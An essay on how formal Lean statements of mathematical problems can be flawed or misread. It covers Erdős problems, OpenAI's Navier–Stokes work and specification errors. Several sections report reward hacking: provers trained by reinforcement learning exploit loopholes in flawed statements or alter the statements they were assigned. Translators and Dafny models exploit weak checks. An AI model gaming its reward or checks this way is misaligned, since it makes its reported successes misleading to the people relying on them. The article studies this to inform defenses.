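Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79 percent) settled the wrong problem, often trivially. The selection argument predicts this pattern, but most of the 50 did not come from flawed statements. Aletheia was not given the website's conventions, so it often used the wrong meaning of a technical term. In fewer cases, the website or Erdős's own paper contained the error.

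Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so not all of them were new discoveries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate, partly because nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

The best evidence for Lean is a remark in *Formal Conjectures* that inspecting AlphaProof's proofs and refutations by hand "primarily reveals misformalizations". The paper gives no percentage.

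In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. It solved nine, and after each solution experts checked that the statement was faithful. We therefore cannot infer from the nine how often the agent settled a flawed statement.

Even after this screening, "nine Erdős problems solved" is too strong a claim. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which they consider unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and proved only a variant of Problem 138. This kind of overcounting can occur even when each formal statement is faithful to its own source sentence.

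### Erdős Problems 124, 56 and 480

In December 2025, Boris Alexeev described on the Xena blog how AI had formalized solutions to about ten Erdős problems with little human help. ChatGPT explained a proof, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned the explanation into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle also exposed several faulty statements.

**Problem 124** concerns lists of different whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every number d on the list is at least 1. The list 3, 4, 7 qualifies because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For this list, the question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7.

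The answer depends on which powers are allowed. If the zeroth power counts, each base contributes a 1, and a short argument works:

1. List all the powers in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and so on.
2. Let x be a power on the list. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding these bounds over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
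4. So each new power is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones. If the earlier powers can make every total from 0 to S, including x extends this to every total from 0 to S + x. No integer is ever skipped.

The harder version excludes the 1s, and possibly other small powers, and requires the bases to have no common factor. The argument then fails immediately because no combination gives 1.

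Aristotle proved the easier version from its Lean statement, without human guidance. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe that version as weaker than Erdős intended, and write that nobody noticed until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* reports a different defect, an unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean code. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so deleting it repairs the statement and leaves the proof valid. The repaired statement is still the easier version, and the harder one needs a separate formal statement.

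**Problem 56** is about sets of whole numbers from 1 to N that contain no k + 1 pairwise coprime numbers (numbers of which no two share a factor above 1). The multiples of the first k primes form such a set, and Erdős asked whether it is always the largest. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian found a counterexample for k = 212 in 1994.

Aristotle's work revealed that the Lean version lacked a hypothesis. The problem is sensitive to such omissions. For example, it assumes that N is at least the kth prime. Without that assumption, N = 2 and k = 2 give a counterexample, because the set {1, 2} is too small to contain three coprime numbers, but only one of its members is a multiple of 2 or 3. A prover that refuted the conjecture this way would reach the right verdict, "false", without any of the mathematics behind the real counterexample.

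**Problem 480** takes an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, ... of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether there are infinitely many pairs m, n with

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

Fan Chung and Ronald Graham proved this in 1984. The Lean version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. When n = 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0, and the right side divides by zero, which Lean evaluates as 0. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, so all of the infinitely many pairs (m, 0) satisfy it. Aristotle found a trivial proof of the Lean version, which the mathematical physicist John Baez attributes to a formalization error.

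### What reinforcement learning adds

Many provers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a statement several times and the kinds of attempt that succeed become more likely. A common method scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that statement.

Suppose a prover makes 16 attempts at each of two statements, earning 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for a failure. The first statement is faithful but too hard, so all 16 attempts fail and the prover learns nothing from the equal rewards. The second is flawed, and 4 attempts succeed by using a shortcut. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's score is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation, so the 4 successful attempts score +1.73 and the other 12 score −0.58. Training then makes the shortcut more common.

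The selection effect therefore applies to a prover's training as well as its results. The prover gets practice at finding loopholes instead of doing the intended mathematics. It does not learn anything false, since its proofs are valid, and checking whether hypotheses contradict each other is a useful habit. A prover can also exploit faults in the checking software. Fixing the software prevents that, but a proof of a flawed statement would be valid even with a perfect checker.

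The clearest measurement concerns a related shortcut, in which the prover changes the statement itself. *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained two models against each other. One combines pairs of existing problems into harder ones, which a translator puts into Lean, and the other is a prover that makes 16 attempts at each. Provers trained to reason at length often rewrite a statement that appears wrong, and some then prove a simpler one.

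To see what training does to this habit, the researchers trained the prover Goedel-Prover-V2-8B without any penalty for altering statements. They recorded the share of statements that it altered in at least one of its 16 attempts:

| Training step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements altered at least once | 42.9% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

With a penalty that cut the reward for a proof from 1 to 0.5 if the prover had altered the statement, the share stayed below 40 percent throughout. The researchers avoided a complete ban because they feared it would also suppress useful self-correction. With the penalty, the prover's score on miniF2F still rose from 77.9 to 80.3 percent, with altered statements counted as failures.

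If each attempt altered the statement independently with the same probability, a rate of about 8 percent per attempt would produce the 74 percent figure, so that figure does not mean that the prover altered the statement in three quarters of its proofs. The corresponding rate at the start of this training would be about 3 percent. Altering statements was already common before the training began.

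Preventing a prover from altering a statement is easier than preventing it from exploiting a flawed one, because a program can check that the theorem proved matches the theorem assigned. When the assigned statement is itself flawed, the program has no correct version to compare it with. Direct measurements of how training on vacuous or trivial statements affects a prover are hard to find. An informative experiment would train the same prover with and without such statements and test both versions on a carefully checked benchmark.

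GAR trains the prover only on statements that the prover proves in some but at most half of its attempts. This filter probably helps, because it excludes trivial statements that the prover almost always solves. But it keeps a flawed statement whose shortcut the prover finds in only a few attempts, until the prover learns to find it reliably.

### Answers that restate the question

Problems that ask for an answer offer another shortcut. Lin and colleagues give the example "find all real x such that x² = 4". If the Lean statement leaves a blank for the solution set, a prover can fill it with

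{x | x² = 4},

the set of all x such that x² = 4. Lean accepts the proof, because the set equals itself, but the prover has not found 2 and −2. Here the formal statement may correctly express what it means for an answer to be right. It does not express the convention that an answer should be more explicit than the question.

A prover trained with a reward for accepted proofs will repeat this trick, since it works on almost any question. One defense is to compare the answer with a known one, but an open problem has no known answer. Lin and colleagues instead let their prover propose a new answer only when every answer suggested to it is an integer or finite decimal, and the new answer must be the same kind of number. This rules out the set above, but it also prevents the prover from proposing a formula or function of its own.

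*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids blanks by asking models to prove or refute a fixed statement. One of its problems is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains three conjectures, one for each value.

A solver's answer can change what some formal statements mean. *Formal Conjectures* discusses a Lean statement of the form `1 / 2 * 2 = ?`, where the solver fills in the blank. Lean infers the number type from both sides of the equation, including the answer. If the solver enters the natural number 0, Lean uses natural-number division, and 0 is correct. The rational number 1 is also correct. The collection prevents this by fixing the answer's type in advance.

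### The same pressure on translators

A model that translates mathematics into Lean can also learn to exploit its reward. If it is rewarded only for code that compiles, it can translate every source as the statement `True`. A less extreme case is dropping a clause that the model cannot express. Restoring the clause would not increase the reward, and each added hypothesis could cause a type error.

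Adding a judge closes the crudest loopholes, but translations with errors that the judge misses still earn the full reward. Suppose the judge never detects truncated subtraction. A translation that uses natural numbers then earns the same reward as one that uses integers, provided both compile. If the natural-number version compiles more often because it needs fewer type conversions, training will favor it. According to Li and colleagues, automatic evaluators often serve as the reward for training translators or as the filter on their output, so the errors they miss matter in practice.

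There is less measured evidence here, and Chen and colleagues got mixed results with the translator they trained using CriticLean as part of its reward.

GAR creates a subtler incentive by rewarding the model that writes new problems when a prover succeeds. The reward is higher when fewer attempts succeed, but zero when all of them fail. If 1 attempt in 16 succeeds without altering the statement, the reward is 15/16, or about 0.94. The reward is the same whether that attempt genuinely solves a hard problem or exploits an obscure loophole in a mistranslated one. The model could therefore learn to write problems that the translator gets wrong.

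### Using easy proofs to find bad statements

Provers are also useful for checking statements, for the same reason of selection. In the example with 1,000 conjectures, reading only the 34 or so successes will uncover 24 of the 30 flawed statements, while reading 34 statements chosen at random would uncover about one. *Formal Conjectures* uses AlphaProof this way on new submissions, before they enter the collection, and on existing ones. Any proof or refutation of an open conjecture leads to a manual inspection.

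The proof usually also helps locate the fault. A proof of Problem 480 that uses only pairs with n = 0 reveals the missing condition on n. Similarly, the first proofs that Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent found for Problems 125 and 741 showed that "density" needed a more precise meaning. After the correction, the agent solved both again.

Lin and colleagues also train their prover to find the double answers that their unique-answer test checks for. The reward is 1 for a proof that works for one answer and 2 for a proof that works for two different answers. The training program counts equal numbers as one answer, so the prover can't get the larger reward by giving "2" and "2.00".

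A short proof is a reason to reread the statement, but the statement may still be correct. Some open problems are easy and had attracted little attention. Aletheia's solution to Erdős Problem 397 is close to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, and a passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089.

A statement can be flawed even when its proof is difficult. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial solution to Problem 75 as the website stated it, but the team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had meant something else.

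## When the source itself does not say what was meant

A faithful Lean version of Erdős Problem 75 would not have prevented the mistake made there, because the website's text already differed from what Erdős meant. Faithfulness relates a formal statement to its written source. People also use the word for two other relations, and a formalization can satisfy one of the three without the others:

| What is compared | Question | Who can answer it |
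|---|---|---|
| formal statement and written statement | Does the Lean code make the claim in the text? | someone who reads both |
| written statement and intention | Does the text ask what its author, or the field, wants to know? | the author or specialists |
| formal proof and written proof | Does the Lean proof follow the argument in the paper? | someone who compares them step by step |

The kernel checks none of these, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. Mensfelt and colleagues also tie their criterion of equivalence to the task, and note that many applications need the criterion to hold for parts of a text as well as the whole.

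### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. A long-standing question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions (one with derivatives of every order) can blow up, meaning that its velocity becomes infinite at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official description, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

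| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | none | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution that lasts forever. |
| B | periodic | none | The same as A. |
| C | unbounded | any smooth force that dies away | For some starting flow and force, no such solution exists. |
| D | periodic | any smooth force that dies away | The same as C. |

OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on September 8, 2026, with a written proof and a Lean formalization. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying it established both C and D, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this resolved one of the six remaining prize problems. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region, and the velocity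 grows without limit as time approaches 1. C says that no lasting smooth solution exists, so the proof also needs a lemma showing that any other solution would have to agree with the one that blows up.

Comparing OpenAI's Lean theorem with C requires checking it against each of Fefferman's conditions. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate Lean version of the problem, is easier to check this way because it cites the conditions by number. For example, its definition of a permitted force for D cites condition 9 and requires all derivatives to decay faster than any inverse power of time. A Lean proof that OpenAI's theorem implies this version would test the theorem against a statement that other people wrote.

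The problem is easy to misstate. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan said on Lean's public chat forum that an earlier Lean version was wrong, partly because it gave each solution a real number T, apparently the time at which the solution ends. Fefferman notes that without a force, smooth solutions always exist for a short time, so a statement that required only a solution up to some T would be a known theorem.

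The public dispute is about whether C is the right problem. A and C could both be true, because C is weaker than the negation of A. If a fluid could blow up without a force, C would follow by setting the force to zero, but C does not imply that a fluid can blow up without a force.

Most specialists had the unforced problem in mind. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepts that OpenAI settled the Clay problem but says that "the most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method of building a force that triggers a blow-up, replies that including a force makes sense because all known fluids are under some external force.

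Fefferman's text supports Córdoba to some extent. Fefferman offers the four options to "give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", so he included the forced version on purpose. A Lean version of C is therefore faithful to both the text and his stated intention. Silvestre objects that the forced version turned out not to retain the heart of the problem, which no check of the Lean code could have revealed.

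Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a counterexample to one of the prize problems may in most cases earn only a small award if the original problem survives after a reformulation. This allowance for loopholes does not cover Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, where a solution in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. Only the problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description" counts. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

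Ten days after the announcement, mathematicians proved a limit on the method. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, start from two features of OpenAI's solution: bounds on how fast the flow, averaged around an axis, can grow, and a shrinking core around the singular point in which the flow is exactly symmetric about that axis. Their argument has four steps:

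1. Suppose the force is real analytic in space, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series. Then the velocity is also analytic at every moment before the blow-up.
2. An analytic flow that is symmetric in a small core is symmetric throughout the surrounding region.
3. The growth bounds then apply to the whole flow there, and not only to its average.
4. A symmetric flow that obeys these bounds cannot blow up.

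A force of zero and uniform gravity are analytic, so neither can produce this kind of blow-up. Howlett describes the result as showing that OpenAI's method can never solve the unforced problem, but the theorem covers only constructions with both features. A variant without the symmetric core, for example, might fall outside the theorem.

The official description also contained an ordinary mistake. For the periodic problem, it required the velocity, but not the pressure, to repeat in space, and an erratum now adds the missing condition. Without it, a fluid that starts at rest could have velocity (t, 0, 0) and pressure −x₁, where t is time and x₁ is the first coordinate. These satisfy the equations, and the velocity repeats because it is the same everywhere, but the fluid speeds up forever with no force applied. The literal version of D has to rule out extra solutions of this kind, so a translator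 who followed the original text exactly would have formalized a stronger statement than the one intended.

### A checked theorem and its written proof

OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as Lean formalizations of the results in the company's papers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean has not checked the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript, though the repository's description could lead a reader to think it has. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They dispute only that the Lean proof is evidence for the written one.

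Their main example is Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript. Given a smooth function F of two periodic variables with average zero, the lemma gives a function φ whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F, and bounds the first m derivatives of φ using derivatives of F. The manuscript needs m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k:

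| Step | Power of \|k\| in the manuscript | Power of \|k\| in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| using the derivatives of F | −(m + 4) | −(m + 5) |
| solving for φ | +1 | +1 |
| taking m derivatives of φ | +m | +m |
| total | −3 | −4 |

In two dimensions the series converges for any total power below −2, so both arguments work. The Lean theorem is weaker than the manuscript's Lemma 8.6, so Lean has not checked the lemma as written, but the mismatch is not a sign of an error in the lemma.

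In the other example, a bound on the pressure in the uniqueness lemma, the Lean proof differs more from the manuscript. The manuscript relies on a cited theorem about operators called the Riesz transforms, acting on functions whose 3/2 power has a finite integral. The Lean proof needs only the easier case of functions whose square has a finite integral. It reaches a different bound with an additional quantity, and Bastounis and colleagues find this bound hard to compare with the original.

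Such changes result from how AI systems write formal proofs. The system uses the written argument as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. If a written step is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the result did not confirm the written proof.

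This matters to anyone who builds on the method, though not to someone who only wants to know whether C is true. Constantin and colleagues took the growth bounds and the symmetric core from the manuscript and state that they have not verified the construction. Neither feature appears in Statement C, so a checked proof of C does not by itself confirm them.

Written proofs still need readers to check them. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have published an account of this construction in two parts, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). They then published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which uses two of OpenAI's ideas. A new proof along similar lines is good evidence that the approach is sound, but it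 does not show that every lemma in the original is correct.

### Is resolving ambiguity harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can be a fully reliable translator of mathematics. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, ... with whole-number coefficients. For a particular polynomial pₑ, the author defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which

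pₑ(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, ..., xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if nₑ does. The argument continues as follows:

1. If nₑ does not exist, the remark has no meaning, so it has no faithful translation.
2. A trustworthy translator must always respond, either with a faithful translation or by reporting that none exists.
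3. It must therefore determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether nₑ exists.
4. No algorithm can do this when k is at least 9, even with the help of an oracle that solves the halting problem (whether a given program eventually stops on a given input).

Step 4 is a theorem. For any computer program, there is a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. A halting oracle could check each input in turn, but the search would never end if the program always stops. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition to construct questions that stay undecidable even with much stronger oracles.

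The weak point is the first premise. Philosophers have long disagreed about phrases such as "the least n" when nothing fits them. Bertrand Russell held that a sentence like "the present king of France is bald" is false, and P. F. Strawson that it is neither true nor false. On Russell's view, the textbook's remark has an easy translation, "there is a least such n, and the equation holds for it", which a program can write without determining whether n exists. If it doesn't, the translation and the source are both false. A translator doesn't need to know whether a claim is true, and can translate "every prime number is odd" without noticing that it is false. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that making the hidden assumption explicit changes the text. That is reasonable, but it rests on a choice about what "faithful" means rather than on a theorem about computation.

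The second premise is also stronger than most users need. The theorem does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues say a reliable one will have to give that answer in many cases.

A worst-case result also doesn't show how often the hard cases occur. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. Lean requires such a proof for ordinary recursive functions, and finds many of them automatically. Definitions can also require proofs. Bastounis and colleagues show a bad translation that uses `sInf`, which returns 0 when no suitable number exists. Lean's `Nat.find` also returns the least suitable number, but it requires a proof that there is one. The translator must either supply that proof or get stuck, and in both cases the problem becomes visible.

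The failures that Bastounis and colleagues report from practice have ordinary causes. In 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. One Lean user examined a book in which 56 percent of the target statements were supposedly complete, and could not find any without a fatal error. Undecidability does not explain a result that bad, or why a reader cannot tell whether a textbook's F includes the real numbers. The reader could settle that question by asking the author or checking an earlier chapter, but not by using more computing power.

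### A problem with a trivial reading

Erdős Problem 728 is about factorials. If a! · b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times log n. The problem asks whether this limit disappears under a weaker condition. Given constants C and ε, with ε small, are there infinitely many a, b and n, with a and b both at least εn, such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n?

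The answer to the question as written is yes, and the proof is easy. If a = n, both sides of the division are n! · b!, so the condition always holds, and a + b exceeds n by b. With b = n/2, the excess is n/2, which is far more than C log n for large n. The requirement that a and b be at least εn excludes very small values but allows these.

A Lean version that copies the text is faithful to it and can be proved in a few lines, but it is almost certainly not what Erdős wanted to know. The natural repair is to require that a and b also be at most (1 − ε)n, which keeps them away from n. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) credits Aristotle with formalizing and proving the problem. The version Aristotle proved includes this upper bound. As with Problem 124, the label "solved" is informative only if the solved version is given with it.

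The literal reading makes the answer obvious, which is some reason to prefer the repaired one. But some of Erdős's problems really were easy, so the surrounding paper and related results are better evidence of what was meant. Here, the known limit for a! · b! dividing n! suggests what the question was meant to test.

Sometimes a proof can make it unnecessary to choose between readings. If it is unclear whether C may be any constant or only a small one, a proof for every C covers both readings. When no reading implies the others, formalizers can state each one separately and record which they think was meant.

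Sources that are false as written, like some of the textbook statements in evaluation sets, call for similar treatment. If a translator silently corrects the error, readers will think the book's statement was verified in Lean. A faithful translation alone leaves the library with a statement that nobody can prove. Keeping the literal version, with a proof that it is false, next to a corrected version records both the error and the correction.

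### Programs often have no precise source

A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. Often its only source is a short request and the expectations of whoever made it, with no counterpart to Fefferman's text. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of customers by age, and the specification requires only that the output be in order of age. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain the same customers as the input rules out that program, but it is still unclear from the request whether two customers of the same age should keep their original order.

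*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that sells formal verification, gives the harder example of a queue that several processes share. Before proving it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that the queue never misuses memory, or that one stalled process cannot hold up all the others. Someone also has to decide what to assume, such as whether a request for memory can fail.

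Wrong specifications have caused bugs in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, three of them in the specifications. Most of the others were in unverified code connecting the verified parts to the outside world, where the proofs' assumptions did not hold.

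Programs also add a relation that pure mathematics lacks, between the code and a model of it. A proof is often about the model, a simplified formal description of the program, which may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe tests by the team behind SysMoBench, a benchmark for machine-written models. The team asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept old votes in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

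This relation is easier to test than intention because a tester can run the program and an executable version of the model on the same inputs and compare the results. A single difference shows that the two are not equivalent, although matching results do not prove that they are.

Intention is harder to test because it exists only in people's expectations. One substitute is a set of example outputs. The specification should accept those that people consider right and reject those they consider wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of machine-written specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Some left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. Language-model judges missed a quarter of these failures.

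Weak specifications do more harm when they serve as a training reward. Tan trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded programs that the verifier accepted. The reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its attempts over several rounds. The share of programs that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. Because both the tasks and the training method changed, the difference between 58.1 and 31.1 percent does not measure how much of the earlier success was spurious.

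## Whether people can keep reading the statements

Every check described so far leaves something for a person to read, if only the source and a few definitions. AI systems now write Lean code by the million lines, so it matters whether people can keep up. Martin Dvořák gave a short version of the hopeful answer on Lean's public chat forum in September 2025: write the theorem, check all the definitions it depends on, and then get a proof "using any means necessary". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

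1. People do not need to read the proofs.
2. What they do need to read is short.
3. They have to review a definition only once and can then reuse it.
4. Competent reviewers find the errors.
5. The number of statements that need review grows no faster than reviewers' capacity.

### Seventeen million unread lines

There is good evidence that people can skip the proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with a great deal of help from Claude. A day later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct (quoted in Singal 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale...*). Reading the code at one line per second would have taken more than six months without a break. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, because Mathlib already defines the zeta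 function.

This confidence applies only to the theorem Lean checked. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. Anyone who wants to rely on those broader claims still has to read the papers' proofs.

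### Short statements and missing definitions

Published collections make formal statements look shorter than they often are. FrontierMath Erdős includes only conjectures that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions, perhaps with short additions. In *Formal Conjectures*, 4,689 of the 7,559 statements are labeled as number theory, which is unusually easy to state in Lean, and only 180 as algebraic geometry. The classification of finite simple groups and the Hodge conjecture, whose statements need thousands of lines of new code, may be more typical of some other fields.

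The length of a written text is a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalize. Kevin Buzzard recalled on Lean's public chat forum that Peter Scholze's challenge, which led to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, could be reduced in under ten lines of text to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects. The proof of that statement took about eight pages, and volunteers formalized it in six months. The reduction, which involved Ext groups that Mathlib did not yet have, took over a year to formalize.

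Once a definition is in Mathlib, everyone can use it, but adding one takes time. Mei and Douglas credit the library's reliability to careful human review, which they say also makes it slow to grow. *Formal Conjectures* describes the delay when a contributor's conjecture needs a missing definition. Mathlib's reviewers have to approve the definition, then it has to appear in a monthly release, and then the collection has to upgrade to that release.

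To avoid the wait, the collection keeps 251 files of its own definitions and lemmas, on topics from the density of sets of numbers to Turing machines, and submits them to Mathlib later. Until then, conjectures depend on definitions that Mathlib's reviewers have not approved. A review can also go out of date, because an update to Mathlib can change what a statement means without changing its text. The collection therefore publishes frozen versions, each tied to one version of Lean and Mathlib.

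Reuse works best when people write and review a whole statement before anyone has a proof. The collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps, and the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere, when mathematicians announced solutions to both in 2026. Lean proofs of the existing statements then confirmed both results. OpenAI's Lean theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the collection's statement, changing only imports, labels, namespace and notation. In these cases, the people who wrote the statement had no stake in whether a particular proof fit it.

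### What reviewers miss

Every contribution to *Formal Conjectures* has to pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Before the first public release in May 2025, Mathlib maintainers and outside experts also audited the general setup and the initial problems. Reviewers now also use language models to compare statements with their sources, in addition to the AlphaProof runs described earlier. Contributors have still had to correct 291 misformalizations:

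| Kind of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| misrepresenting the text | 140 | Erdős Problem 944 fixes a graph's vertices in advance. |
| misunderstanding Lean's types or operators | 103 | A condition on natural numbers accidentally includes 0. |
| missing an unstated convention | 23 | A question about large N also covers small N. |
| copying an error in the literature | 15 | A later source drops "at most" from a condition. |
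| misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced parenthesis changes what a limit applies to. |
| following a mathematical error in the source | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 has a trivial solution as written. |

Problem 944 is to determine whether certain graphs that need at least four colors exist. The faulty version required such a graph on every set of vertices, which is impossible when there is only one vertex, because that graph needs only one color.

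The first, second and fifth rows make up 87 percent of the corrections. In those cases the source text was accurate and explicit, so a reader comparing it with the code had enough information to find the error. The true share of such errors may be lower, because people are more likely to notice them than mistaken conventions.

The later audit that found at least 14 unfaithful statements among 100 may understate the problem for research mathematics. The sample included 43 tests and basic facts about definitions, and nearly all statements of those kinds have proofs. The paper does not report how the errors were distributed, but if all 14 were among the other 57 statements, the error rate there would be about 25 percent.

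A second reader helps. Feng and colleagues had experts link each phrase of a source to the matching Lean code, and another expert reviewed every item. The final annotations overlapped 81.9 percent with the first versions. Some of the changes may only have moved the boundary of a phrase, but a single expert's reading was clearly not definitive.

FrontierMath Erdős relies heavily on one reader, Thomas Bloom. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, and when a problem had several versions, Bloom chose the most representative. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. Few people are better qualified, since Bloom runs the website that catalogs these problems. But if Bloom misreads a statement, Comparator will enforce the wrong version for every AI system tested.

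Even after approving a statement, experts may have to explain what its proof settled. Erdős Problem 741 uses the word "density", which can mean any of several measures of how much of the whole numbers a set contains. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open.

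### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Readers can also report a fatal error in a correct result. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, its group von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group if the group is countable and has two technical properties, ICC and property (T).

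J. L. Nielsen responded with a paper calling the disproof "invalid". According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted online, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent failures. Nielsen formalized both in Lean and concluded that the conjecture "remains open".

Running the code cannot settle such a dispute. If both sides' proofs compile, all their formal theorems are true, and at least one side has misdescribed what its theorems mean.

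Nielsen was wrong that the conjecture remains open, because either of two other counterexamples disproves it without using OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructed a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another pair. MathWorld also lists the conjecture as disproved, in Weisstein's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*.

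Zhou also explains how OpenAI's construction works:

1. Each group combines a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it.
2. The algebra of the combined group depends on D only through its dual, a space of points with a measure, and through the way H acts on that space. The algebra does not record how the points of the dual multiply.
3. Two different choices of D can therefore give the same algebra. In a much simpler case, the cyclic group of order 4 and the group of pairs of elements of ℤ/2 both have duals with four points, so their algebras are the same.
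4. In OpenAI's main pair, one D has elements of order 4 and the other does not. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so only one of the combined groups has elements of order 4, and the two are not isomorphic.

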